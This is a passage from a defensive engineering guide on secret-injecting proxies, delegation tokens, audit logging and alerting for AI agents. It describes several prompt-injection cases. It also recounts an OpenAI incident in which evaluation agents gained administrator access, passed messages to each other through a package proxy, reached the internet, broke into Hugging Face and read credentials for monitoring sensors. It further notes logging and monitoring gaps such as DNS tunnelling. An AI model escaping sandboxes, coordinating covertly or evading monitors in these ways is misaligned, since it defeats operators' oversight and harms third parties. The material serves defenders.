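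The agent begins by registering a session. It connects to the broker through a Unix socket, and the operating system reports which process is calling, so the agent cannot claim another identity. It then requests a capability. Adapted to the pull request example, the main part of the message would be:

```json
{
  "session_id": "sess_example",
  "intent": "open_pull_request",
  "cap_type": "HTTP_PROXY",
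  "resource": {"secret_id": "GITHUB_TOKEN"},
  "scope": {
    "method": ["POST"],
    "host": "api.github.com",
    "path_template": "/repos/example-org/billing/pulls",
    "body_schema_ref": "jtd:CreatePullRequest.v1"
  }
}
```

The last field refers to a schema, a formal description of the fields the body may contain and their types. The broker compares the request with the operator's policy and grants it, denies it or requires further approval. The policy must not rely on the `intent` field, because the agent writes it and may do so after reading an injected instruction.

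If the broker agrees, it gives the agent a handle, a reference that works only in that session and on that connection. The agent sends the handle with the content of each request. The broker accepts the call only if the session is active, the handle has not expired and the agent has calls left in its quota. Each call also needs a higher sequence number than the last, a value never used before and a recent timestamp, so nobody can record a call and reuse it.

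The broker next checks the method, host and path, then the size and headers, and rejects any authentication header the agent supplied. It also validates the body against the schema and, if validation fails, stops the request before using the credential. If every check passes, the broker makes the call itself and removes secrets from the reply. In the final stage, it can produce a cryptographic proof that its audit log is consistent.

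For SSH, the permission specifies the remote host, the user, a command template, the number of arguments and a maximum output size. It also includes the server's public key, so the broker refuses to run the command on an impostor server with the right host name.

The checks added less than a millisecond in Jin and colleagues' tests, so the main drawback is compatibility. Git and other ordinary tools are not built to request a capability, so the agent has to use CapSeal's tools instead, and someone has to write a schema for each kind of request. The prototype also assumes that an attacker has no administrator rights on the broker's machine, and it does not support several tenants or brokers on different machines. An agent can still use a capability to send harmful content, such as a correctly formed pull request with a backdoor in the code.

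CapSeal therefore suits valuable operations with a predictable form, such as issuing refunds. A coding agent that makes hundreds of different calls a day would need too many schemas.

### Passing narrower permissions to other agents

A CapSeal handle is useless outside its session, so an agent can't pass it to another agent. But many agents divide their work among sub-agents, and if they share one bearer token, each sub-agent has all its authority. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, propose tokens that become narrower each time one agent delegates to another. They call this narrowing attenuation. For the billing repository, a chain might look like this:

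| Holder | Permitted actions | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Person who starts the work | Read, push and open pull requests in two repositories | 8 hours |
| Main agent | Read, push and open pull requests in billing | 1 hour |
| Sub-agent that reviews tests | Read billing | 10 minutes |

An authorisation broker creates a new token at each delegation step. It won't issue a token with more authority than the previous one, and it binds the new token to the workload identity of the agent that will use it, so a thief on another machine cannot use a stolen copy. Only the agent bound to a token can delegate it further. The broker signs each token with a key that no agent holds, so an agent can't remove a restriction. When the operator revokes a token, every token derived from it also stops working.

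Dantuluri and Sundi tested the broker in 2,000 random scenarios in a simulated environment with 8,100 possible actions. A compromised sub-agent could perform all 8,100 with an ordinary bearer token, but an average of 1.5 with the narrowed tokens. The difference follows almost directly from the set-up, since each scenario defined a small task and the broker allowed nothing outside it. The test shows that the broker enforces its rules, but not how small real tasks are. The broker also rejected 200,000 forged tokens. A stolen token worked when the attacker could present the victim's workload identity, so the binding is only as strong as the platform's proof of that identity.

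Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product built on the same principles. Their test broker is about 160 lines of unreleased code, and they have not tried it with a live model or a real agent framework. The broker can refuse an action outside the delegated task, but it cannot recognise a harmful action within it. For example, if the main agent in the table follows an injected instruction to open a malicious pull request in billing, its token permits that. The researchers' claim that the broker blocks confused deputy attacks, which they define as unintended uses of legitimate authority, is therefore too strong.

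GitHub would not recognise a delegation token of this kind, so the proxy has to verify it and then supply a credential that GitHub accepts. The proxy can request a GitHub token with only the repositories and permissions listed in the delegation token, and use its own rules to enforce limits that GitHub's permissions can't express.

### How detailed the rules should be

Detailed rules may become impossible to maintain. Hardy's paper gives evidence from Tymshare, where the rule for whether a program could open a file eventually needed fourteen logical operators. Each new permission created security problems in previously safe programs, and each new restriction broke working ones. A company with dozens of agents and services could easily run into the same problem, and someone under pressure to restore a broken task would probably allow all requests to the host.

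Relying on the provider's permissions avoids most of that work, and those permissions still apply if the proxy has a flaw. But they are often too coarse. The GitHub token above is as narrow as GitHub allows for its task and can still merge code. Some services offer only a key with full access, so the proxy's rules may be the only limit on what the workload can do.

Tymshare's rule had to cover every program on a shared system, whereas a proxy's rules can cover one workload and one task. That keeps each policy short enough to read, though the number of policies still grows. Operators can limit this growth by using templates for common tasks and deleting each policy when its task ends.

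The best compromise is to set the narrowest permissions the provider offers and then write proxy rules only for the dangerous actions those permissions still allow. An action deserves its own rule if it is hard to undo, sends data to outsiders, spends money or gives someone new access. Reading files in a repository the agent already works on rarely needs one. When a service combines safe and dangerous actions in one request format, as GraphQL does, blocking that format is usually better than maintaining a complicated rule for it.

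## What the proxy should record, and how to keep the record trustworthy

Even tight rules let some harmful requests through, such as a well-formed pull request that contains a backdoor. The operator therefore needs a record of what each workload did with its secrets and what else it tried to do.

The proxy is the best place to keep most of that record. It receives every request that needs a secret before authentication and applies the rules that allow or refuse it, and the workload can't edit its files. An agent's transcript is weaker evidence, because a malicious package in the sandbox can send requests that never appear there. GitHub's log is independent of the workload but covers only requests that reached GitHub, so it omits merges the proxy refused and placeholders sent to another server.

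Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, uses an invented case to explain why it matters who writes a record. A firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from the chat window, and the mail gateway's log records its delivery. But the authorisation server, which issues the approvals the firm's policy requires, has no approval for that email. An auditor with only the agent's log might have accepted the claim.

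The proxy's log has gaps too. It contains nothing about traffic that bypasses the proxy, and little more than a host name for connections the proxy forwards without decrypting.

### The decision record

These are three records from the agent that fixes bugs in the billing repository:

```json
{"time": "2026-10-07T09:14:22.318Z", "request_id": "req-7f3a01",
 "workload": "billing-fixer/sandbox-12", "person": "priya", "task": "issue-482",
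 "secret": "github-billing", "host": "api.github.com", "port": 443,
 "method": "POST", "path": "/repos/example-org/billing/pulls",
 "policy": "billing-fixer v7", "rule": "open-pull-request",
 "verdict": "allowed", "reason": "rule_matched", "enforced": true,
 "reply_status": 201, "provider_request_id": "GITHUB-REQUEST-ID"}

{"time": "2026-10-07T09:16:05.770Z", "request_id": "req-7f3a02",
 "workload": "billing-fixer/sandbox-12", "person": "priya", "task": "issue-482",
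 "secret": "github-billing", "host": "collector.example.net", "port": 443,
 "method": "POST", "path": "/upload",
 "policy": "billing-fixer v7", "rule": "default",
 "verdict": "refused", "reason": "host_outside_binding", "enforced": true,
 "reply_status": null, "provider_request_id": null}

{"time": "2026-10-07T09:21:48.102Z", "request_id": "req-7f3a03",
 "workload": "billing-fixer/sandbox-12", "person": "priya", "task": "issue-482",
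 "secret": "github-billing", "host": "api.github.com", "port": 443,
 "method": "PATCH", "path": "/repos/example-org/billing/pulls/479",
 "policy": "billing-fixer v7", "rule": "default",
 "verdict": "refused", "reason": "method_not_allowed", "enforced": true,
 "reply_status": null, "provider_request_id": null}
```

In the first, the agent opened its pull request. In the second, something in the sandbox sent the GitHub placeholder to a host outside the token's binding. In the third, the agent tried to change a colleague's pull request, which the policy lets it read but not edit.

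The proxy should record the time in UTC, from a synchronised clock, because an investigator will compare it with other logs. It should take the workload identity from the platform, and the person and the task from the component that started the sandbox, rather than copy any of these from headers the workload wrote. According to the *Audit record reference*, Docker's records contain the signed-in user, a sandbox ID that survives restarts and, when Docker can identify it, the agent's name.

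The `secret` field holds the secret's name, never its value. Adding a version number is useful because a proxy may keep sending a cached token after the operator has replaced it. The second record can name the secret only if each secret has its own placeholder. A shared string such as "proxy-managed" would show only that the request contained some placeholder. The small open-source proxy sproxy generates a random placeholder for each session, and its sample record of a blocked request names the GitHub token.

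The proxy can find a placeholder in a request to a forbidden host only if it reads the request. If it refuses as soon as it receives the CONNECT message, it can log only the host and port. It can instead complete the encrypted connection with the workload, read the request and refuse it without contacting the destination.

A request's method and path describe the action, but often not its effect. Zhao criticizes a draft standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) on this point, because its minimum audit fields include the action requested but not details such as an email's recipient. For a pull request, the source and target branches are in the request body, which the proxy already parses to enforce its rules. It can therefore log those two fields without keeping the rest. If the connection target, TLS name and Host header disagree, the proxy should record all three.

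The reason should be a short code that operators can search for and count. Kodathala's gateway uses codes such as `path_denied:/etc/passwd`. Docker has separate codes for a request that matched a deny rule, one that no rule allowed, and one refused because the policy had expired or failed to load. Without separate codes, an outage that blocked every request could look like a burst of attempted misuse.

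The `enforced` field is needed because a proxy may log verdicts without acting on them, for example while an operator tests new rules. Docker calls this audit mode. Docker describes a sample record as a blocked request, but the record's enforcement mode is `audit`, which Docker defines as not enforcing the policy. An investigator who read only the verdict could conclude that the proxy had stopped a request that went through.

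The reply status comes from the service, so it should be empty when the proxy refuses a request. Infisical's *Activity Logs* uses one status field for both service replies and proxy refusals, and enters 403 for blocked requests. GitHub also returns 403 for some requests, so a reader has to check the verdict to see whether the proxy or GitHub refused.

The `request_id` links this record to the agent's transcript and the provider's log. The proxy should generate it, because a workload that chose its own could reuse the ID of a legitimate request. The open-source project agentic-community adds a second ID that carries over to sub-agents and resumed runs, so one search finds everything a task triggered. Its software accepts IDs from the caller, which is reasonable between trusted services, but the proxy should record an ID from an untrusted workload in a separate field.

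The proxy can return the number in a response header and in the text of each refusal, and the agent's software should log it with the tool call. A provider may ignore a number the proxy sends, so the proxy should also save the provider's own request ID. GitHub returns one in the `x-github-request-id` header. AWS also returns one and stores it in CloudTrail, its activity log.

### What to leave out

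A log that copied whole requests would become a second store of secrets, probably with more readers than the first. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* recommends removing authorization headers, cookies, secrets in query strings and signed URLs, while keeping the connection name, the policy decision and the correlation numbers.

The proxy can keep the secrets it injects out of the log by recording each request as the workload sent it, before adding the secret. Infisical does this, so the log contains only the placeholder even when a service expects its token in the path. But a workload can also send other secrets, such as an attacker's token or a key it found in an old file. The proxy should therefore log the values of only a short list of harmless headers. Docker also removes the query string from the path, which keeps the signatures of most signed URLs out of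 the log.

Recording request and response bodies requires the most caution. Help Net Security reported in October 2026 that the demonstration version of Tuskira's gateway stores the bodies of language model requests and replies, up to 1 MiB each, so its console can display them. Those bodies contain whatever prompts and code the agents send, and any secret that a tool has printed into the context. One setting turns storage off, but a team that moved the demonstration into production unchanged would accumulate private code and conversations. Since March 2026, Cloudflare's AI Gateway, a proxy for model APIs, has had a setting to log only metadata, according to Cloudflare's *Log AI Gateway request metadata without storing payloads* (2026).

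An operator may still need a few bodies, for instance to find out what a refused upload contained. The operator should keep those in a separate encrypted store with fewer readers and delete them after days rather than months.

An investigator sometimes needs to know whether two requests carried the same secret, without learning the secret. HashiCorp's Vault replaces most strings in its audit log with an HMAC, so equal values produce equal entries. A proxy could do the same with an unknown token it removed from a request. An ordinary hash would be safe enough for a long random token, but anyone with the log could guess a short password and check it against the hash.

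Masking code can also fail, so it is safest not to pass the secret to the logging code. HashiCorp's *HCSEC-2024-01* (2024) describes a flaw in Vault where turning on unmasked logging for one destination could also put unmasked values in the others.

The workload also controls the text of the path, so it could forge a log entry by including characters that are read as a line break, followed by fake entry text. To prevent this, the proxy should write each record as JSON and escape those characters.

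### Which agent made the request

If ten agents share a GitHub token, GitHub's log attributes all their requests to one account. If the token belongs to a developer, the log also mixes the agents' actions with the developer's. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) and *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) both describe this mixing, and the latter recommends credentials that identify the person and the agent separately. A signed token can do this with an `act` (actor) field that names the agent acting for the person.

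The proxy's log can record which workload made each request, because the proxy identifies the workload before it adds the shared token. Someone investigating an unwanted pull request can look up its time and request number in the log to find the sandbox and the person who started the task.

That answer is only as reliable as the workload identity. *AI Identity* describes how SPIRE, a program that issues identities to workloads, checks facts such as the process's user ID, its Kubernetes service account and the fingerprint of its container image before issuing one. Another process on the same machine therefore can't get the identity just by asking for it. Infisical's proxy reads the agent's name from an access token, so if one agent stole another's token, the log would record the thief's requests under the victim's name. Tuskira's gateway can let the caller choose its own profile, in which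 case the profile is not good evidence of the caller's identity either.

Identifiers also have to stay the same for as long as anyone might consult the log. IETF's *AI-Auth* (2026), an early draft on agent authentication, makes audit records depend on an identifier that stays the same for the life of the workload identity. Operators also shouldn't reuse identifiers, because an investigator could then mistake this week's sandbox for last week's.

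The provider's log is more useful if each task has its own token. Chinmina, a service that issues GitHub tokens to automated build jobs, logs the pipeline, job, build number and branch behind each token request, along with the repositories and permissions the token covers. GitHub's enterprise audit log can include a SHA-256 hash of the token used for an action. If the proxy logs the same hash, an investigator can match the two logs even when the request numbers are missing.

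### Making changes to the log detectable

An intruder who gets into the proxy may want to remove the evidence from its log, and so may an administrator. A hash chain makes many such changes detectable. For each record r_i, the proxy computes a hash from the record and the hash before it:

```text
h_i = H(h_(i-1) || r_i)

h_1 = H(h_0 || record of the pull request)
h_2 = H(h_1 || record of the refused upload)
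h_3 = H(h_2 || record of the refused edit)
```

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, || joins two pieces of data end to end, and h_0 is a fixed public value. If someone changes "refused" to "allowed" in the second record, the record no longer produces the stored h_2. If they replace h_2 as well, h_3 no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log. Deleting a record from the middle or swapping two records also breaks the chain. *QCIVET* (2026) notes that an undetected change to a single record would require a different record with the same hash, which is infeasible to find for SHA-256.

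The verifier must hash the same bytes the proxy hashed, so each record needs a fixed JSON encoding. Kodathala's gateway also numbers its records. Its verifier recomputes the chain from the start and reports whether the first fault is a gap in the numbers, a wrong previous hash or an altered record.

But nothing in this calculation is secret, so whoever controls the program that writes the log can alter the second record, recompute every later hash and produce a valid chain. Cutting off the end of the log is even easier. *BioFirewall* (2026) points out that every prefix of a valid chain is itself valid, so the result looks like a log that stopped earlier. A keyed hash stops someone who can write to the log's storage but doesn't have the key. It doesn't stop someone who controls the proxy, because the proxy needs the key to write new records.

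The chain therefore needs an outside anchor. At intervals, the proxy sends the latest hash and the number of records to a system that its own administrators can't alter. This could be a public transparency log such as Sigstore's Rekor, a timestamp authority, or a storage bucket that prevents deletion for a set period. An auditor recomputes the chain up to the anchored record and compares the hashes. A bucket in a separate company account may be enough to detect tampering by an intruder on the proxy. It is less convincing to a customer who doubts the company. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) argues that an append-only log within the operator's control still requires trust in the operator.

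*AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by language models, notes that the interval between anchors determines how much recent history someone could remove without being detected immediately. At 20 requests a minute, hourly anchors leave up to 1,200 records exposed, while anchors every minute leave up to 20. A proxy could reasonably anchor every minute and after each high-risk action, such as a merge.

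sproxy has a command that verifies its audit chain, and its log is normally a file in the project directory. If the agent runs under the same user account without a sandbox, it may be able to edit that file, so the log should go somewhere else before anyone relies on the check.

Even an anchored chain can't reveal an event the proxy never logged. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a similar log for agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. Once an intruder controls the proxy, they can write false records or none, and the chain will still verify. Zhao proposes comparing the log in both directions with a record the agent doesn't write. GitHub's log can serve this purpose for a proxy, because the proxy doesn't write it. An action in GitHub's log with no matching proxy record means that a record is missing or that someone used the token outside the proxy. The comparison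 works best for changes, because providers often don't log every read.

### Storage and retention

The proxy should send its records within seconds to a store outside its own machine, where it can add entries but not change or delete them, because an intruder can destroy any records not yet sent. According to Docker's *Audit logs*, each developer's machine writes records to a temporary file and completes it after five minutes, 1,000 events or 50 MiB, whichever comes first. Docker tells operators to collect only completed files, so the last few minutes of records could be lost if the machine is lost.

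Docker's cloud service keeps records for 90 days, which is too short if nobody notices an attack until the fourth month. A million decision records at roughly 500 bytes each take up 500 MB, so keeping them for a year is cheap. Some operators will also be legally required to keep logs. Zhao notes that the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, from December 2027 for the first group of uses. The Act requires those logs to be kept for at least six months.

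Old records also contain personal information about who worked on what, and deleting them one by one would break the chain. Kodathala's gateway encrypts the sensitive content and includes only a digest of it in the chain. When the retention period ends, the gateway erases the content but keeps the rest of the row, so the chain can still be verified. The remaining fields include the verdict and possibly a person's name. A proxy that logs no bodies has little content to erase, so it may be simpler to start a new chain each month and delete whole months, keeping only their final hashes.

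### When logging fails

If the log's disk fills up, the proxy has to either stop serving requests or serve them without a record. HashiCorp's *Audit devices* says that Vault doesn't answer a request if none of its enabled log destinations can record it, because ignoring such failures would give attackers an opening. OpenBao, an open-source fork of Vault, has the same rule. Lens' *Audit Trail* explains that the agent platform writes records in the background and deliberately favours availability by letting the agent continue if a write fails.

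An attacker could exploit either policy. Under Vault's rule, a workload could stop every other agent by flooding the proxy with requests until the disk was full. Under Lens's, the same flood might disable the log just before the request the attacker wanted to hide. Rate limits for each workload make both attacks harder.

The strict rule is better for requests that receive a secret, because investigators will most need to see those. The proxy should write the verdict to its local disk before it adds the secret, then write the reply status as a second entry with the same request number. If the proxy crashes between the two entries, the log still shows that a request may have gone out. Vault also logs the request and response separately. The proxy can keep handling requests if the remote store fails, since the local disk can hold records until the store returns.

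HashiCorp's *Blocked audit devices* recommends adding a second log destination and setting an alert that fires before the disk fills. Each destination also needs a time limit, because a network connection that accepts data but never confirms it could leave requests waiting indefinitely. With several destinations, Vault considers a request logged once any one of them records it, so only the combined logs are complete.

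Lens advises operators to check for missing records by comparing the regular heartbeat entries they expect from each agent with those in the log. Operators can detect a gap between two records sooner from sequence numbers, but they need the missing heartbeat to tell that the records have stopped.

### What three products document

| | Infisical | Docker | Lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caller | Agent | User, machine and sandbox, and the agent if known | User, agent or system, with organisation and project |
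| Request | Method, host, port and path | Host and port, plus method and path if the policy checks each HTTP request | Domain, method, path and bytes transferred |
| Secret | Name, and where in the request it went | No field | No field listed |
| Decision | Verdict and matching service, without a reason code | Verdict, rule, policy and reason code | Success, failure or error |
| Content | No header values or bodies | No prompts, output or parameter values | Tool parameters and results, and shell output |
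| Storage | The operator's own log system | Files on each machine, kept until someone deletes them, or Docker's cloud for 90 days | Lens's database, with no set retention period |

Of the three, Docker's records are the best for showing why a request failed, and Infisical's are the best for showing which secret a request used. Lens records the most about what an agent did, but this includes shell output, which contains whatever a command prints, so its audit database needs as much protection as the files the agents work on.

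Infisical's default log level hides requests that the proxy forwarded without a credential, which could include an upload to an unlisted host if the operator hasn't blocked such traffic. The log also omits requests that fail before forwarding, such as those with malformed proxy authentication. According to Infisical's current *Activity logs*, a proxy running on a developer's own machine keeps no record of individual requests unless the developer names a log file.

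Docker's audit log covers only sandboxes on developers' machines, and only those of licensed users under an enforced organisation policy. A developer who isn't signed in produces no audit records, so an empty log may only mean that nothing was being recorded. None of the three describes a hash chain in its log documentation, and an operator who wants one will have to add it where the records are collected.

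## Recognising attempted misuse in the log and acting on it

In the sample log, something in billing-fixer's sandbox sent the GitHub placeholder to collector.example.net, and the proxy refused the request. The cause could have been an agent following a planted instruction, or a monitoring library that copies every request, including the placeholder, to a server that collects traces. The decision record would be the same in both cases, so the operator needs further checks to tell them apart.

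### Five kinds of event

A placeholder sent to a host outside its binding is the strongest sign of the five, because requests to other hosts rarely need to contain one. microsandbox's *Sandboxes that lie about their secrets* gives the example of a prompt injection that makes an agent post its OpenAI placeholder to an unknown domain. It also describes the main innocent case, in which a library exports a session's tool calls and headers to the team's own trace store. A wrong binding can also make legitimate calls look like violations, as when the operator binds a key to openai.com, the proxy requires an exact match, and the workload calls api.openai.com.

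The destination and timing of refused requests usually distinguish attempted misuse from harmless causes. If a credential's binding is wrong, the refused host belongs to the right service and the refusals start with the first call. A tracing library contacts the same configured address in every session. A single request to a host that nobody recognises, made soon after the agent read an outside web page, fits neither pattern.

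Operators of microsandbox can have it block such a request silently, block it and log a warning, block it and terminate the sandbox, or let named hosts receive the bare placeholder. The last option suits a trace store, since the placeholder is worthless. Silent blocking protects the secret but hides the attempt. In version 0.5.0, naming a host that may receive placeholders replaces an earlier setting to terminate the sandbox, so operators who want both should test the result.

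By default, microsandbox builds each placeholder from the environment variable's name (for example, `$MSB_OPENAI_API_KEY`), so anyone reading a log can see which secret the placeholder stands for. But a predictable string could also come from a tutorial or code sample, so a random placeholder is better evidence that something read the sandbox's environment.

An authentication header that the workload should not have is nearly as serious. It may contain a harmless credential, such as a sample key from a test suite or a short-lived token from a registry login. To check, the proxy can compare a keyed hash of the unknown token with hashes of the operator's secrets and of tokens it has let through. If nothing matches, the token may belong to an attacker, as in the Claude Cowork case.

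If the value matches one of the operator's secrets, that secret has leaked. The workload may have found an old copy, or a bound host may have sent the value back in a reply. Varlock warns that without a sandbox, an agent can also start a process outside the proxy and fetch the secret from its source. dvergr, a small open-source project for sandboxed agents, plans to add an alarm for real secret values being sent to unbound hosts.

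Amazon's client libraries automatically request the machine's own credentials from a cloud metadata address when they find no keys elsewhere, so a call to that address isn't necessarily attempted misuse. NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Security Posture and Control Trade-Offs* calls these probes "active network behavior, not harmless fallback checks". NemoClaw, which configures OpenShell sandboxes for agents, sets `AWS_EC2_METADATA_DISABLED` to true for every process of the OpenClaw agent. After that, a call to the address probably comes from something other than Amazon's libraries, so it deserves more attention. The setting covers only credentials for Amazon's virtual machines, and libraries for other clouds may still probe.

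Where the probes are still enabled, timing again helps distinguish them from misuse. A library normally makes its call when it first needs credentials, in every session that uses it. A request for an ordinary-looking host name that resolves to the metadata address has almost no innocent explanation.

Repeated refusals across different hosts may mean that a workload is trying to find a route out of the sandbox, or that an installer is trying a list of download mirrors. The number of hosts matters more than the number of refusals, since 400 refusals for one host usually come from a client that keeps retrying. Docker's proxy log makes both numbers easy to see because it groups requests by sandbox, host and rule, and gives the count and latest request time for each group. To check whether an installer is responsible, the operator can rerun the task in a fresh sandbox and see whether it contacts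 the same hosts.

Repeated authentication errors need a separate check because an operator's mistake can also cause them. At E2B, a company that hosts sandboxes for agents, if an operator misspells or deletes a secret's name, the proxy forwards the request without the credential header. The service then rejects the request, and it looks as if the workload is trying bad credentials. If the errors began just after a configuration change and the proxy's log shows that no secret was injected, the operator probably caused them.

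An unusual volume of permitted calls is the weakest sign of misuse, because a large task can look much like theft. Retries repeat the same path and usually follow errors or timeouts, while copying a database produces many successful requests for different records. Volume is best compared with earlier runs of the same task, since normal use may differ a hundredfold between two agents with different jobs.

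Knowing which program sent the request helps with all five events. OpenShell identifies the program behind each connection from the kernel's record of the program's path, and checks the file's hash in case someone has replaced it. A metadata call from Amazon's command-line tool is much less worrying than one from a script the agent wrote a minute earlier. An attacker can still misuse a trusted program, so a trusted sender justifies lowering an alert's priority but not discarding the alert.

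### Choosing which events raise an alarm

Hostile requests are rare, so a rule that wrongly flags even a small share of ordinary traffic can produce far more false alarms than real detections. The illustrative figures below assume a proxy that handles 100,000 requests a day, of which 10 are hostile.

| | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of hostile requests caught | 90% | 50% |
| Share of other requests wrongly flagged | 0.5% | 0.005% |
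| True alarms a day | 9 | 5 |
| False alarms a day | About 500 | About 5 |
| Chance that an alarm is genuine | 1.8% | 50% |

The last row is the number of true alarms divided by all alarms:

```text
Rule A:  10 × 0.90 / (10 × 0.90 + 99,990 × 0.005)    =  9 / 509  ≈ 1.8%
Rule B:  10 × 0.50 / (10 × 0.50 + 99,990 × 0.00005)  =  5 / 10   ≈ 50%
```

If each alarm takes ten minutes to review, rule A would require about 85 hours of work a day and rule B less than two. Rule A catches more in theory, but reviewers would soon start closing its alarms unread.

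Rule B misses half of the hostile requests, but one attack often produces several, and the operator needs to notice only one. If all ten hostile requests came from the same attack and the rule missed each independently, the chance of missing them all would be 0.5^10, or about one in 1,000. The real chance is higher because a rule tends to miss similar requests for the same reason. Missing a request also does no immediate harm if the proxy has refused it.

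The operator can therefore use both rules. Rule B should page someone, while rule A's matches stay in the log as context for sessions that have already raised an alarm. Placeholders used outside their binding and unexplained authentication headers are usually rare enough to page on. Metadata calls are too, if the automatic probes are turned off. Refusals should raise an alarm only when they involve more than a set number of different hosts in one session. Unusual volume can normally go in a daily report unless it is extreme.

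When an alarm has an innocent cause, the operator should correct that cause, for example by fixing the binding or turning off a library's probe. Allowing the refused host also stops the alarm, but it gives the workload a new destination. In NemoClaw, such an approval lasts until the operator destroys and recreates the sandbox.

### What the log cannot show

The proxy's log gives little sign of misuse that stays within policy. Once a poisoned tool result has steered an agent into sending data out, Anthropic writes, "the log just shows a successful, authorized API call". Anthropic therefore scans tool results before the model reads them, although this adds delay and misses some attacks.

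Thakker described a case of this kind to Help Net Security as an exercise for security teams. A support agent reads a ticket with hidden instructions, and over the next week it includes a few of other customers' records in each reply to the attacker. Every request is permitted and the volume is normal. The provider's log may contain details the proxy leaves out. If the helpdesk software logs which records the agent opened and who received each reply, an investigator can look for replies sent to one customer after the agent opened another's record.

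Canary values can reveal such a theft sooner. A canary is a fake value that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, such as an invented customer record or a key with no permissions. Placeholders are not canaries, because the workload uses them routinely. If the invented customer's name appears in an outgoing reply, the agent has disclosed data it should not have. If someone tries the fake key, the provider's log shows the attempt, even if it came from another machine and never passed through the proxy.

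Anthropic used a canary after the phishing exercise in which Claude Code sent out AWS credentials. Staff had shared the successful prompt in an internal Slack thread, and someone noticed that some of the company's agents read Slack. They added a canary string to the thread to find out if an agent picked it up. A canary raises an alarm only when something accesses it, so a thief who takes three particular records will probably miss the fake one. Backup and search tools may also read a canary, so the operator should exclude them from the alarm.

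The proxy also cannot log traffic that never reaches it. Network flow logs record most of this traffic, listing each connection's source, destination, port and size. If the firewall is configured to let the sandbox contact only the proxy, any other successful connection from the sandbox in the flow log means the firewall has failed.

DNS queries need their own log, separate from the network flow log. *Tracekit Box* (2026) cites a September 2026 OpenAI report about a research agent that reached an outside chatbot by tunnelling through DNS, which the network filter did not cover. A flow log may show only that the sandbox contacted a permitted DNS server, while that server's query log shows the domain names the sandbox looked up. Amazon's flow logs omit queries to Amazon's own DNS servers and calls to the instance metadata address.

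Strong isolation also creates a monitoring gap. Companies that evaluated Claude Cowork found that its virtual machine appeared to their endpoint security software as a single opaque process. Anthropic lets administrators export event logs afterwards but acknowledges that this is not live monitoring. A team that depends on such software needs to arrange another source of events from inside the virtual machine before deployment.

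### What a refusal should reveal

A proxy's refusals can also help an attacker who is steering the workload. If the proxy returns "no such secret" for one name and "not permitted" for another, the workload can find out which secrets exist by trying names. Different messages for an unlisted host and for a host outside a secret's binding would similarly reveal the allowlist. Subramanian and Sengupta (2026), in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, recommend that a program holding an agent's credentials use the same message for every denial, but they did not test how much this helps.

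Identical refusal messages make honest mistakes harder to debug, and an agent that doesn't know why a request failed may look for a workaround. A reasonable compromise is for the proxy to name the rule when the workload has used the wrong method or path on a service it is allowed to use. Refusals that involve a secret, an authentication header or a forbidden destination should all have the same text and status code. The text can say that policy forbids the request, that retrying will not help, and that the operator can look up the request number. The specific reason for these refusals should appear only in the decision record. A fault, such as an unreachable secret store, can have its own message because it is not a denial.

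### OpenAI's July 2026 incident

An incident at OpenAI shows how a company can detect misuse and still respond too late. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in sandboxes that had no direct internet access. The sandboxes downloaded software through JFrog's Artifactory, which OpenAI ran on its own network as a package proxy. Artifactory did not inject credentials here, and the agents held a credential for it that many workloads shared. That credential alone let them post messages to each other by writing files to Artifactory. Agents also exploited flaws in the software to gain administrator access and later to reach the internet.

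On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep, in which a program checks many machines for open services. Responders traced it to a hacking evaluation called ExploitGym and found that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop, and OpenAI's technical report gives no reason. Port scans are unsurprising in a hacking test, so the staff probably thought the test was enough to explain the alert.

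Heavy agent traffic made Artifactory unavailable late on 4 July. The next day, responders found that agents had administrator access. They took the system offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. By 6 July they had also removed the shared credential from new workloads. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand its significance. The evaluations resumed on 7 July.

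The rebuilt Artifactory had rejected three attempts to reach outside addresses on 6 July. About 35 hours later, agents got through by another route. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity on its own network again until 19 July:

| Time on 19 July (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | A monitoring tool raises an alert about unusual calls by Artifactory's cloud identities |
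| 14:43 | Agents use stolen credentials to read 956 secrets from a cloud secrets manager |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the evaluation runs |

The figure of 956 comes from the timeline in OpenAI's report. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* repeats the number from that report, so it is not independent confirmation. The secrets included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's own monitoring tool. On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion, which Hugging Face had made public four days earlier.

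The agents read those secrets more than two and a half hours after the first alert on 19 July. Pausing the runs at that alert might have prevented this. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false positive. It is also building tools to stop whole classes of evaluation at once, and to end runs automatically when nobody answers a page. Pausing by default works only with precise alarms, since rule A's 500 false alarms a day would pause work almost constantly.

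OpenAI also says its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made that judgment after the breach, when it knew what to look for.

### Responding to an alert

The first step is to stop injecting credentials for the workload that caused the alert. The operator does not need to be certain of misuse, because this is easy to reverse and affects only one workload, whereas revoking a shared token would stop every agent that uses it. One of Thakker's questions for response teams is whether they can stop one agent without taking down customer support, and stopping injection lets them do so. The proxy should refuse the workload's requests rather than forward them without a credential, and it should close open connections, including database sessions. It can do all this automatically when a workload sends a placeholder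 to an unknown host.

The operator should then preserve the evidence before anyone cleans up. This includes the proxy's records, the agent's transcript, the flow and DNS logs, and the provider's log, which may have a short retention period. Terminating the sandbox can destroy its disk and memory, so it is better to cut its network access and take a snapshot first. The snapshot may contain secrets, so the operator should restrict access to it. Investigators should also keep the suspect text somewhere that no other agent reads.

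Whether to rotate a secret, which means replacing it and revoking the old one, depends on what the records show:

| Finding | Rotate the secret? |
|---|---|
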